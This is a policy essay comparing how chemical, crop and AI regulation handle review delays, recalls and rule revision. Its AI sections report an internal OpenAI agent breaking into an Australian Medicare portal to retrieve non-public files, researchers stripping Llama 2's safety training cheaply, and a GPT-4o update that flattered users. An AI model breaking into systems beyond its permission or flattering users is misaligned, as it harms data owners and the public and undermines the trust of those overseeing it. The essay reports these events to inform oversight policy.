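In the US Government Accountability Office's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of the 19 manufacturers interviewed reported delays in the Environmental Protection Agency's reviews, which they attributed to causes such as too few staff and reviewers without the right expertise. Six said that slow reviews gave old chemicals an advantage over new ones. The auditors did not check these accounts and warned that so small a sample cannot represent all manufacturers. They also compared the programme with 13 standard management practices and found that it did not follow most of them.

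Health and environmental groups blame the companies for the delays. In *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, the Environmental Defense Fund and three other groups counted 278 cases held up for more than a year as of April 2025, and classed every one as waiting for the company. They also calculated that companies had raised the EPA's workload in 2025 by 37% by submitting basic information late, which forced the agency to redo assessments.

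The groups' own breakdown weakens the claim. In 78 of the 278 cases the company was disputing the EPA's view of the risk, and in another 75 the two sides were negotiating the terms of an order, so those delays can't be attributed to the company alone. In the other 125 cases the company had only to sign an order or do something else the agency had asked for. That is close to the EPA's figures for the same week, which listed 427 notices under review, 136 of them waiting for companies and 291 waiting for the agency. Companies were therefore holding up about a third of the queue and the agency about two thirds, although some of the agency's share must be rework that companies caused.

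Staff shortages explain part of the delay. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) traced missed deadlines to the agency's trouble recruiting and training people. When the EPA put a dedicated team on 79 overdue applications for low-volume chemicals in spring 2025, it reported that the team finished the risk assessments in two months, but these were the easy cases. Funding for the wider chemical review programme, which also covers old chemicals, rose from an average of $59.7 million a year in 2016–2022 to $96.4 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026). Over much the same period, new notices fell by more than half, from 450 to 192 a year. A backlog still remained, and the Congressional Research Service cautions that more money may not speed up complicated reviews.

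Fees were supposed to help pay for the EPA's chemicals programme. The law lets them cover up to a quarter of its costs, which the EPA estimates would be $36.7 million a year, but between 2019 and 2024 the agency collected $5.5 million or less in every year but one. Most of the money comes from charges for evaluating chemicals already on the market, and the EPA starts those evaluations in batches, so the income is uneven. In 2024 the EPA raised its charge for reviewing a new chemical from $16,000 to $37,000, with a large discount for small companies.

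The EPA's authority to charge fees under TSCA was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A temporary funding law that President Trump signed on 2 September extended it only to 11 December, according to Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Congress put off a wider rewrite of TSCA as the midterm elections approached. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chemicals in Commerce* (2026) describes a draft that would require the head of the EPA to personally explain each missed deadline in writing. At present, the agency only has to refund the fee when a decision is late.

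### Chromium under REACH

For its most hazardous substances, REACH sets a date after which nobody may use them without authorisation. A company that applies in time may keep using the substance until the Commission decides. ECHA's committees have ten months to draft their opinions on the risks and the economic case, and the Commission then drafts a decision for the member states to vote on. Each authorisation has a review period, usually four, seven or 12 years, after which the holder must apply again.

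Platers use chromium trioxide to give metal a hard or shiny coating, and it can cause lung cancer in workers who breathe it in. The cut-off date for using it without authorisation was September 2017. A group of suppliers applied in 2015 on behalf of hundreds of plating firms, and ECHA's committees gave their opinions in 2016. The Commission did not decide until December 2020, and the platers kept using the chemical in the meantime.

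In April 2023 the Court of Justice annulled most of that authorisation, in a case brought by the European Parliament, because the Commission had granted it on inadequate information about workers' exposure. Firms that had relied on the suppliers' application then had to file their own. The Commission expected so many applications that in September 2023 it asked ECHA to draft a general restriction on these chromium compounds instead. ECHA published its proposal in April 2025. A restriction sets one set of conditions for every user, so officials do not have to judge hundreds of similar factories one at a time.

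Under both systems, delay keeps existing products in use. Delay in REACH authorisation leaves workers exposed to them, and delay at the EPA prevents possibly safer new chemicals from replacing them.

### Bills that would make AI models wait

No American law yet requires a developer to get permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026 according to Targeted News Service, would require it for advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, an earlier bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release.

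Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, developers could release a model by default, and the government could stop it in an emergency. Jacobs's office describes this power in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as one for "a serious and immediate danger", and also lists civil penalties and compulsory incident reports. According to Transformer, the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Schiff has praised a similar idea, independent monitors within the companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

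Resident evaluators could start a review earlier, while the developer was still training the model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s, and moves them on after a few years so that they do not grow too close to the staff. A similar arrangement for AI would work only if the government had enough people who understand the work.

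The US government currently has few resources for evaluating AI models. Its main evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Congress gave CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, about a tenth of what the EPA spent on a chemical programme that cannot meet its deadlines. Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded, and its 2025 report covered tests of more than 30 models over about two years. Responsibility for release decisions in the United States is also unsettled. In August 2026, senators asked the administration which agencies and officials decide on model releases, and named five bodies that might be involved (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

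### What 90 days means for an AI model

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which mostly involve software.

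If the length of the tasks AI models can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, it will grow by a factor of about 1.8 during a 90-day review, 3 during a 180-day review, 10 in one year and 100 in two years. Transformer reports that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for a factor of 32. METR estimates that the best public models can complete tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If the trend held for two more years, that figure would be about 2,700 hours, more than a person works in a year.

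The trained parameters of the model under review stay the same while officials examine it, though better prompts and tools can draw more out of them. A sound test result in March therefore still largely describes that model in June. The factor of 1.8 does not measure danger, since a model that finishes software tasks that are 100 times longer is not 100 times more likely to help with a biological attack. METR's trend could also slow down or speed up.

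Delay amounts to refusal much sooner for an AI model than for a crop. A 13-year-old potato variety can still sell, but a model that was the best in the world when it entered a two-year queue would then have to compete with cheaper and far more capable models, perhaps from countries with no queue. Tests also go out of date, because tasks that separated dangerous models from harmless ones at the start of a two-year review would probably be easy for every new model by the end. A rule about release does not stop a developer from using the model internally, including to build the next one, so a slow review widens the gap between the models companies have and those regulators have seen.

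The workload depends on the number of reviews as well as their length. If five developers each released four models a year and each review took 90 days, evaluators would have 20 reviews a year and about five under way at any time, which a well-staffed office could manage. If reviews took two years, as they have at the EPA, 40 models would be under review at once. Legislators would also have to decide whether each update counts as a new model, the same problem that APHIS has with each new insertion of DNA.

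### When the deadline passes

A deadline has little effect unless something happens when an agency misses it. For half a century, the EPA has had 90 days to review a new chemical. Before 2016, a company could go ahead if the agency had not acted by then, so the agency had to choose which chemicals to contest, and it let most through with little scrutiny. Now the company must wait for a decision, and the agency misses the deadline nine times out of ten.

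Approval by default has already appeared in plans for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and developers could release the model anyway if CAISI ran out of time. Such a rule restrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can finish its evaluations on time. A developer could also benefit from submitting its evidence late, as the health groups accuse chemical companies of doing, unless the clock stopped while evaluators waited for answers.

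Refusal by default protects the public when an agency is overworked, and it gives developers a strong reason to hand over good evidence quickly. It also lets officials avoid hard decisions indefinitely, as the Commission did with maize 1507. Pioneer sued over the delay and won in 2013, but it still has no decision. Models age so fast, judging by METR's figures, that a developer would have no use for a court victory that took even a year.

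At the US Food and Drug Administration, fees tied to performance have worked better than a deadline alone. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies for reviews in return for commitments on how quickly it would finish them, and typical approval times fell from about two years to about one by the end of the decade. Drug companies pay far more than chemical companies do, and the largest AI developers could easily afford to do the same. An agency that depends on such fees may become too eager to please the companies that pay them, so its targets should be for reaching a decision, whether that is approval or rejection.

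Legislators could also set different defaults for different types of release. If evaluators missed a 90-day deadline, a developer could sell access to a model that stays on its own servers, with safeguards in place, while the review continued. A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights would have to wait for a decision.

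## What can be undone, and how rules are revised

A wrong decision matters less if somebody can reverse it. Two genetically modified crops, StarLink maize and LL601 rice, entered the American food supply without approval for human consumption. Removing each took years, even though the food industry wanted them gone. Legislatures have found rules at least as hard to repeal.

### StarLink maize

In 1998 the EPA approved StarLink maize for animal feed and industrial uses but not for human food. The plant makes an insecticidal protein, Cry9C, that withstands cooking and breaks down slowly in simulated stomach fluid. Some food allergens share those properties, and the EPA could not rule out that Cry9C was an allergen. Farmers therefore had to keep StarLink, and any other maize grown within 660 feet of it, out of food and exports.

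EPA's *Draft White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein* (2007) puts the area planted with StarLink maize at 9,018 acres in 1998 and 350,000 in 2000, less than half a percent of American maize. But in September 2000 a coalition of groups opposed to biotechnology had taco shells from Washington shops tested, and the laboratory found StarLink DNA in them. Kraft withdrew the shells within days, and recalls eventually covered more than 300 products.

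*StarLink Corn Controversy* (Segarra and Rawson, 2001) describes the search for the rest. Aventis, which by then owned StarLink, agreed to buy the whole 2000 harvest at 25 cents a bushel above the market price of about $2. Early estimates put the cost at $60 million to $100 million. By late October Aventis had located all but 1.2 million bushels of that harvest, but the 1999 harvest had gone too far through the grain trade to trace. A strip test costing $5 to $7 could detect one StarLink kernel in 400, while the DNA test that the campaigners and the FDA used could detect one in 100,000, or less than a kernel per bushel. A test that sensitive can detect contamination from a very small crop in a great deal of grain.

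Nobody knows the full cost. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) cites one study that estimated farmers' lost revenue at $26 million to $288 million. Another study found that maize prices fell 6.8% for a year, which would be roughly $1 billion on sales of about $15 billion. Large harvests were also pushing prices down at the time.

The StarLink recall worked. Mills and grain handlers ran more than 4 million tests on over 4 billion bushels, and the EPA estimated that the highest exposures fell from 57 micrograms of the protein per person a day in 2000 to 0.007 in 2006. In April 2008 the EPA (2008) concluded that more testing would add no protection, and the FDA withdrew the testing advice it had issued in January 2001. According to the EPA, no scientific evidence links StarLink to allergic reactions.

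Removing the crop took seven years, even though it had one wealthy owner, a cheap test could detect it, and people and animals were steadily eating the supply. Afterwards the EPA stopped approving engineered crops for animal feed alone and began requiring developers of insecticidal crops to supply a quick detection method.

### LL601 rice

LL601 was an experimental rice that tolerated the weedkiller glufosinate. Aventis began field trials in 1998, ended them in 2001 and never applied to sell the rice. Bayer then bought the business.

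*Genetically Engineered Rice* (Endres and Gardner, 2006) reports that in January 2006 Riceland, the largest American rice cooperative, found traces of engineered DNA in the previous year's harvest and assumed that they came from maize or soybeans carried in the same vehicles. Further samples in May tested positive for Bayer's trait. The Department of Agriculture learned of the problem on 31 July. It reviewed the rice's safety and approved a test for it before telling the public on 18 August, almost seven months after Riceland found the first traces.

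The strain had got into the seed of Cheniere, a conventional variety. Both had grown at a research station linked to Louisiana State University between 1999 and 2001, but government investigators could not establish how they mixed, even after spending 8,500 staff hours and visiting more than 45 sites (Weiss 2007, *Probe Into Tainted Rice Ends*). Farmers who sued alleged that the contamination had reached more than 30% of American rice land (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Bayer To Pay $750 Mln To Settle Genetic Rice Lawsuits*).

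Rice futures fell by nearly 14%, though they recovered within weeks. Japan banned American long-grain rice. Europe had bought up to a tenth of American long-grain exports, but its ports turned away so many shipments that the trade stopped. In July 2011 Bayer CropScience (2011) agreed to pay growers up to $750 million.

The FDA had found no health concern, and in November 2006 the Department of Agriculture legalised LL601 because it closely resembled a rice already cleared. Legalisation did not remove the rice, so from 2007 the industry had to clean its seed supply itself. Nor did it help exporters, because American deregulation does not bind Europe or Japan.

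GAO counted six such releases into the food or feed supply by 2008. Developers reported most violations themselves, because government inspectors did not routinely test for genes that had spread from trial plots. Endres and Gardner recommended that developers provide a detection test for every variety they plant outdoors, including those they do not intend to sell.

Rice and maize are also relatively easy to recover, since neither spreads far unless farmers plant it. Scotts, the lawn-care company, tested a weedkiller-tolerant creeping bentgrass whose pollen reached wild relatives outside the trial site. In 2007 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, the legal maximum, but a grass growing in the wild cannot be recovered by buying it back.

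### Chemicals that do not break down

A company can recall a tin of paint stripper because somebody owns the tin and knows where it is, but it cannot recall solvent that has evaporated. This matters little in the long run for most chemicals, because sunlight and bacteria break them down, but persistent chemicals accumulate while companies release them and remain after they stop.

How much a ban on a chemical can undo depends on how quickly the chemical breaks down. Suppose factories release 100 tonnes a year for 20 years before a government bans it. If half of what is in the environment breaks down each year, about 144 tonnes remain when the ban starts and about 0.14 tonnes ten years later. If half takes 50 years to break down, about 1,750 tonnes remain when the ban starts and about 1,520 tonnes ten years later.

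Until 1977, General Electric's factories discharged into the Hudson River up to 1.3 million pounds of PCBs, the toxic oils that Congress banned in TSCA. Between 2009 and 2015 the company dredged 40 miles of the river at a cost of about $1.7 billion and recovered roughly 310,000 pounds. Dredging was possible only because the PCBs had settled in the mud of one river. PFAS, a group of fluorinated chemicals, also persist in the environment, which is the main reason for the EU's proposal to restrict them.

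### Switching off a model

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, users send it requests but don't have a copy, so the developer can add a filter, block an account, replace the model or shut it down. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had started flattering users and agreeing with whatever they said.

Withdrawing a model leaves in place the code it wrote and any smaller models that competitors trained on its answers. Users also come to depend on particular models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many subscribers complained that the company restored it for them within days.

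An open-weight model is a file that anyone can copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Meta sent takedown requests, which made the file harder to find but could not delete copies people had already saved. People with a copy of a model can also remove its safety training. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200.

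Aventis could test grain at a limited number of mills and buy it from farmers who were happy to sell, and the contaminated stock shrank as animals ate it. None of these advantages exists with a copied AI model. Copies are not used up, and someone who wants one for an attack will not sell it back. Most users move to better models within a year or two, but that does not help if the newer open models have the same dangerous ability. Once a harmful model is out, governments can only protect the targets, for example by fixing vulnerable software or making DNA suppliers check their orders.

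A developer can keep the ability to recall a model for a while by running it on its own servers before publishing the weights. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and watched how people used each one before publishing the next. Delaying release helps only with harms that appear during the wait.

### Recall powers and incident reports

The AI Act distinguishes withdrawal, which stops further supply of a system, from recall, which means getting the system back from those who have it or disabling it. The Commission can request either for a general-purpose model, but the provider of an open-weight model could comply only with a withdrawal. California's SB 53 gives the state no recall power.

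A recall cannot start until somebody reports a problem, and companies have reasons to delay reporting. American chemical companies must tell the EPA about evidence of substantial risk within 30 days. In 2005 DuPont agreed to spend $16.5 million on penalties and environmental projects to settle claims that it had withheld information on PFOA, including evidence from 1981 that the chemical passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. The EPA had learned of that evidence from a lawyer suing the company.

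The EU's Code of Practice gives developers two days to report that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. These periods generally start when the developer learns of the incident.

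An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long it can take a government to learn that an AI agent has breached its systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed the public tip inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff read the email a day and a half later, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of the breach.

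OpenAI told the agency it had found no sign that the model had reached patient records. It later said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

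Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the incident and 29 after. A five-day limit would have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. California's duty probably would not have applied, because the state's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk. A reporting law would do more if it also required developers to monitor their agents as they run and specified whom to notify. Riceland's delay was similar, because most of the seven months went on working out what the traces were.

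### Rules that outlast their reasons

Congress left the core of TSCA unchanged from 1976 to 2016, even though the 1991 asbestos ruling had shown that the EPA could hardly use it. Companies had little reason to want a stronger law, and the people untested chemicals might harm did not know they were at risk. Senator Frank Lautenberg began introducing reform bills in 2005 and died in 2013, before any had passed. By then states had begun to write their own chemical laws, and manufacturers preferred one federal law to many state laws.

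Strict rules are no easier to change. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that gene-edited plants were GMOs, the Commission took until April 2021 to publish a study of the problem and until July 2023 to propose a law. The new rules entered into force eight years after the ruling and will apply ten years after it. The seed companies and farmers who would have gained from edited crops had few products to show, while opponents could defend a law already in force.

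The REACH revision failed after six years of preparation. The Commission promised it in its 2020 chemicals strategy and postponed it several times. In 2025 officials discussed ideas with member states, including a ten-year limit on each registration. That September the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the draft, according to National Law Review. A month later Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told ministers that there was no timeline, and on 27 April 2026 she announced that the Commission would not propose the revision.

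Her reason was that companies needed legal certainty. The Council of the European Union also cites high energy costs and competition from foreign producers that do not meet EU requirements. Chemical industry groups welcomed the decision and civil society groups opposed it (Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026)). The German chemical industry fought REACH before its adoption but now calls it a world-class benchmark (SCI's *EU REACH regulation*), and companies that have paid to comply with a law have less to gain from changing it.

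Even so, much of REACH can change without a new law, because its list of restrictions is in an annex that the Commission can amend with the member states' agreement. A week before Roswall's announcement, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/859* (2026) added a restriction on 2,4-dinitrotoluene in manufactured articles. The EU Chemicals Platform counted six more restrictions in the final stages that July. Officials can use the annex to add chemicals, but not to change what companies must test or who pays.

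Congress is considering changes to TSCA that would mostly make it harder to restrict chemicals. The House published a draft on 15 January 2026 and the Senate published another on 26 February. Neither had been formally introduced by 24 March, according to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). In September 2025, more than 100 industry groups had asked Congress for faster reviews and stronger scientific standards (Chemical Processing's *Industry Coalition Pushes for TSCA Changes as EPA Fee Authority Nears Expiration* (2025)).

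Hill Heat's *The Toxic Substances Control Act Fee Reauthorization and Improvement Act of 2026* (2026), which criticizes the Senate draft, singles out a "more likely than not" threshold for regulating toxic risks, the ordinary standard in civil trials. If that threshold applied to the risk finding, an agency could not restrict a solvent it judged 40% likely to pose an unreasonable risk, however many people used it.

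### Expiry dates

Legislators sometimes try to prevent lock-in by putting an end date on a permission or a power. How well this works depends on what happens if nobody decides in time whether to renew it.

EU approvals for modified crops last ten years, and a company that wants to renew one must apply a year before it expires. The old approval continues until the EU decides, as it has for MON 810, so the company loses nothing if the decision is late. The deadline makes companies update their evidence but does not force the Commission or the member states to decide.

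The cut-off dates for authorisation under REACH, known as sunset dates, put more pressure on companies. They worked for HBCDD, a flame retardant in polystyrene insulation. Its sunset date was August 2015, and a group of 13 producers received permission to continue only until August 2017, by which time manufacturers were selling a substitute. Sunset dates worked less well for chromium trioxide because many platers had no good substitute.

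The EPA's authority to charge fees is a different case, because when it expires the regulator loses money and the companies save it. An expiring budget therefore gives the most bargaining power to whoever minds least if the agency runs short. The approaching deadline got Congress's attention. The Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026) counts five hearings since 2025 and describes broad agreement that the EPA needs the money. But all that Congress had passed by the deadline was the ten-week extension. The EPA had already lost the chance to charge the makers of five chemicals before the original deadline, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

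### Review clauses in AI law

The AI Act requires the Commission to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. Four years is short compared with the 40 years it took to overhaul TSCA, but the abilities of AI models change far more in four years than the properties of solvents do. The Code of Practice is easier to revise because it is not legislation. The Act directs the AI Office to encourage its review and adaptation, particularly as technical standards appear.

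The Code also requires developers that sign it to reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks inadequate. They must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. Like the renewal of a crop approval, these duties require companies to produce fresh evidence on a schedule, but a model stays on sale unless the Commission acts.

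The EU can also postpone a rule quickly. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The EU moved the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It left the main duties on general-purpose models in force. The postponement needed far less agreement than the REACH revision because nobody had to settle what the new rules should be. But a delay also gives companies time to lobby for weaker duties before they have spent anything on complying.

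Legislators who want a real review of AI models could make permission to serve a model expire after a year unless the developer tests it again with the best current methods. The cost would be modest, because developers replace most models within a year or two, and the new tests could find abilities that the old ones missed. The expiry would not stop people from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

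## What happened to innovation

Regulation can change how much companies invent, what they invent, and where they do it. A firm that loses the right to sell a toxic solvent might close its laboratory, move its chemists abroad, or put them to work on a safer solvent. European research totals would fall in the first two cases but would not show the third. Public debate is mostly about the amount of innovation, but researchers have better evidence on its direction.

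A comparison of total research spending in Europe and America is weak evidence about the effect of their rules, because the regions differ in many other ways. Chemical companies use oil and gas as raw material as well as fuel, and American firms have had cheap shale gas. The EU's share of world chemical exports was already shrinking before REACH, according to a study cited in the European Commission's *Commission General Report on the operation of REACH* (2018). In farming, American companies can patent a plant variety, which European patent law does not allow. The average American farm is about ten times the size of the average European one, so a trait that saves labour on big fields has more buyers there. European supermarkets also began removing genetically modified ingredients from their own brands in the late 1990s, although no law required it. Any of these differences could cause a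 gap in research spending even if the rules were identical.

### Chemical patents before and after REACH

In *Regulatory push-pull effects on innovation*, Ghisetti and Quatraro (2015) measured the amount of innovation by counting patent applications from 1990 to 2011. They studied 288 firms in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain that had registered substances for use in food. The firms filed fewer applications on average after REACH took effect. But European chemical patenting had been declining since 2000, and once Ghisetti and Quatraro removed that trend, they found no significant change in chemical patents, environmental patents or patents overall.

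Every European chemical firm had to comply with REACH, so the study has no unaffected firms to compare them with. Its post-REACH period also coincides with the financial crisis, and its data end seven years before the last registration deadline. The evidence is therefore weak, but it supports neither the hope that REACH would cause a surge in invention nor the fear that it would stop research.

Research on the direction of innovation has focused on the EU's list of substances of very high concern. Listing a substance warns companies that they may later need authorisation to use it, but does not ban it. Customers often react at once. In a survey of firms for the European Commission, 39% had received requests from clients to remove listed substances from their products. Among firms affected by a listing, 30% had started looking for another formulation and 9% had begun developing new substances.

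Biggi (2023), in *Risk, Precaution, and Regulation in Chemical Search and Innovation*, examined how listing changed what inventors claimed. He collected 3,120 patent families, each made up of the patents on one invention in different countries. Every family claimed at least one of 44 substances listed between 2008 and 2011, including the paint-stripping solvent NMP. Chemical patents list many compounds, 69 on average here, because applicants want protection that extends beyond the invention itself. About 31% of the families were filed after the EU listed a substance they claimed. Biggi matched these with earlier families similar in breadth, citations, number of inventors and family size.

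Patent families filed after listing claimed 39.8% more compounds, and 23% more compounds that had never appeared in a European patent claim. New combinations of compounds also became more common, by 2% according to the paper's text and 4% according to its table. Biggi concludes that regulation pushed inventors to search more widely.

The matching does not support that conclusion well enough. It pairs patents by their characteristics but not by year, so a general drift towards longer claims could look like an effect of REACH. The sample also leaves out any company that abandoned the listed substance, because its later patents would not mention the substance. The results table marks the two main effects as highly significant but gives standard errors far larger than the effects, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong.

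*Steering responsible innovation* (Biggi, 2024) uses a stronger design. The EU added substances to its list in different years, so a researcher can compare changes in patents after a listing with changes over the same period where listing had not yet had an effect. This staggered difference-in-differences comparison largely cancels out anything that affects all chemical patents in a given year, such as better drafting software. Using European patents from 1990 to 2016, Biggi found that inventions became substantially more novel and significantly less toxic after listing.

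This is the best evidence that REACH steered research towards safer chemicals, but it holds only if the two groups of patents would have followed parallel trends without the list. The EU lists substances that scientists already regard as hazardous, and companies may have been moving away from them anyway for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

Patent counts are also an imperfect measure of new products. A company can patent a substitute and never sell it, while a paint maker that swaps one common solvent for another may have nothing to patent. The same caution applies to a report by the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, which found more patents for alternatives each time a new chemical rule appeared (Burke, 2013, *Report Finds Stronger Regulation Spurs Chemical Innovation*).

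### What registration cost

Companies spent an estimated €459 million to register 2,998 substances for the 2013 deadline, or about €153,000 per substance and €69,000 per registrant. Individual bills ranged from about €500 to €666,000. EUbusiness puts the direct cost of the first two deadlines at €2.3 billion to €2.6 billion, roughly half a percent of one year's sales by the European chemical industry.

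Small firms bear a heavier burden than the average suggests. Their registrations cost 5% to 25% more than those of large companies, depending on tonnage, and they spread the cost over fewer sales. A €60,000 registration comes to €60 a tonne for a company that sells 1,000 tonnes in a year, and €6,000 a tonne for one that sells ten. REACH reduces the burden by requiring fewer tests at low volumes and charging smaller companies lower fees. But some Italian dye makers, which may each sell hundreds of dyes in small quantities, warned that they would have to drop part of their range.

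Almost a third of the companies surveyed had lost a substance because a supplier decided it was not worth registering. These were usually speciality chemicals with low volumes and thin profit margins. More than half of the companies that lost a substance then did research to find a replacement. The withdrawals prompted some innovation, but much of it went into replacing substances that had worked.

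When the Commission asked firms about REACH, 35% said it had reduced their capacity to innovate and 11% said it had increased it. Nearly a third had moved research staff to compliance work, at least temporarily, but 23% had launched a new product or service using what they learned from registration. Companies have a reason to exaggerate burdens to the Commission, so it helps to check their answers against what they did.

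Companies registered about 195 new substances a year under REACH up to early 2017, and the rate has since risen to about 360. ECHA saw no sign that REACH had slowed the introduction of new substances. Comparison with the years before REACH is rough, because the previous law covered new chemicals from ten kilograms a year, while REACH starts at one tonne. REACH therefore relaxed the rules for new chemicals made in small amounts. It also lets companies develop a product without registering the substance if they notify ECHA, although large firms file 84% of those notifications.

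### Fewer new chemicals in America

American companies sent the EPA an average of 617 premanufacture notices a year between 2010 and 2015, according to the EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. They sent 416 in fiscal year 2017, the first full year after Congress rewrote TSCA, then 178 in 2019 and 167 in 2024.

The American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023) points to the fee for a notice, which rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018. The higher fee explains at most part of the fall in notices. More than half of the total decline had already happened by the end of the 2018 fiscal year, just before the fee rose, when notices were down to 371. The reform, with its compulsory finding for every chemical and its long queue, is the more likely cause of that early drop. Companies do not seem to have switched to the exemption for low-volume chemicals, since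 applications for it also fell, from 395 in 2017 to 234 in 2024.

Many notices never lead to a product. Companies must also tell the EPA when they start making or importing the chemical, and they have done so for only about 35% of the notices filed since 1979. These reports fell too, from an average of 382 a year in 2010–2015 to 124 in 2024. The count does not separate safer solvents from additional dyes, so it does not establish what the public lost. But it does suggest that the American reform reduced the flow of new chemicals more than REACH did, although REACH requires much more data.

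### European field trials

Before applying to sell a modified crop, a developer has to test it outdoors, and in Europe each trial requires notifying the authorities. Notifications peaked at 254 in 1998, the year the EU's standstill on approvals began. They fell to 61 in 2001 and an estimated 33 in 2002, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*, the campaign site GMWatch's copy of a report in *Nature Biotechnology*. Over the same years, American developers notified 900 to 1,100 trials a year. Two thirds of the large companies surveyed by the Commission's researchers had cancelled at least one project, and respondents cited the unclear legal situation.

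Trials recovered somewhat after the standstill and then fell again. Developers submitted more than 100 applications in 2009 but only 41 in the first five months of 2012, according to WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012). Only ten of the 41 were for plants with new or improved traits, and most of the others tested plants that companies had already developed. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* counts 1,687 notifications for 1991–2001 and 868 for 2002–2018, or about 153 a year and then 51, even though the EU had gained 13 members. By 2026 developers were submitting only a handful of new applications for conventional transgenic plants, according to Testbiotech (2026), a German group critical of genetic engineering.

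Public opposition was also a cause. Activists tore up trial plots, which they could find because the authorities had to publish the locations. Farmers Weekly's *Number of GM field trials in Europe in decline* attributes BASF's 2012 move of its plant research to the United States to public opposition. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. It stopped developing crops meant only for Europe but kept research sites in Ghent and Berlin. The slow approval of its Amflora potato may have contributed to the decision, but the company would have had trouble selling genetically modified food in Europe under any approval system.

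Some research survived. *Worldwide study on field trials of biotechnological crops* found trials in 11 European countries. Belgium, Sweden and the UK were the most active in testing new kinds of plant, many of them gene-edited. The EU's new law on gene-edited plants may lead to more trials.

### Which firms and crops can afford approval

Two surveys for CropLife International, the seed and pesticide companies' trade association, have estimated the cost and time needed to develop a new genetically modified trait. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average at $136 million and about 13 years from discovery to sale. In 2022 another consultancy, AgbioInvestor, put it at $115 million and more than 16 years. Regulatory work took up about a quarter of the cost in the earlier survey and over a third in the later one. Both surveys relied on figures from a few of the largest companies,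 and CropLife uses the results to argue for lighter rules. They also cover traits cleared in several countries, so the estimated cost of an American trait includes European import approval.

Regulatory costs of this size favour crops that cover millions of hectares. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on regulatory work and earns $10 a year for each hectare planted. With a trait planted on eight million hectares of American maize, less than a quarter of the crop, the developer would recover the money in six months. American strawberries cover roughly 20,000 hectares, so even if every grower paid $100 a hectare each year, recovering it would take 20 years.

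This arithmetic helps explain why nearly all modified crops grown worldwide are soybeans, maize, cotton and oilseed rape, and why large companies own most of the traits. In Europe, multinationals ran 65% of field trials and small and medium-sized firms ran 6%, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*.

Small developers struggled in the United States too. Miller and Bradford (2010), in *The regulatory bottleneck for biotech specialty crops*, found hundreds of research papers from 2003 to 2008 on engineered fruit, vegetables, nuts and flowers, but almost none of these plants had reached the market. A plum resistant to plum pox, a virus that mostly harms European orchards, did get clearance. Scientists at the US Department of Agriculture developed it, with years of trials in Poland, Romania and Spain. Growers may plant it in the United States but not in Europe.

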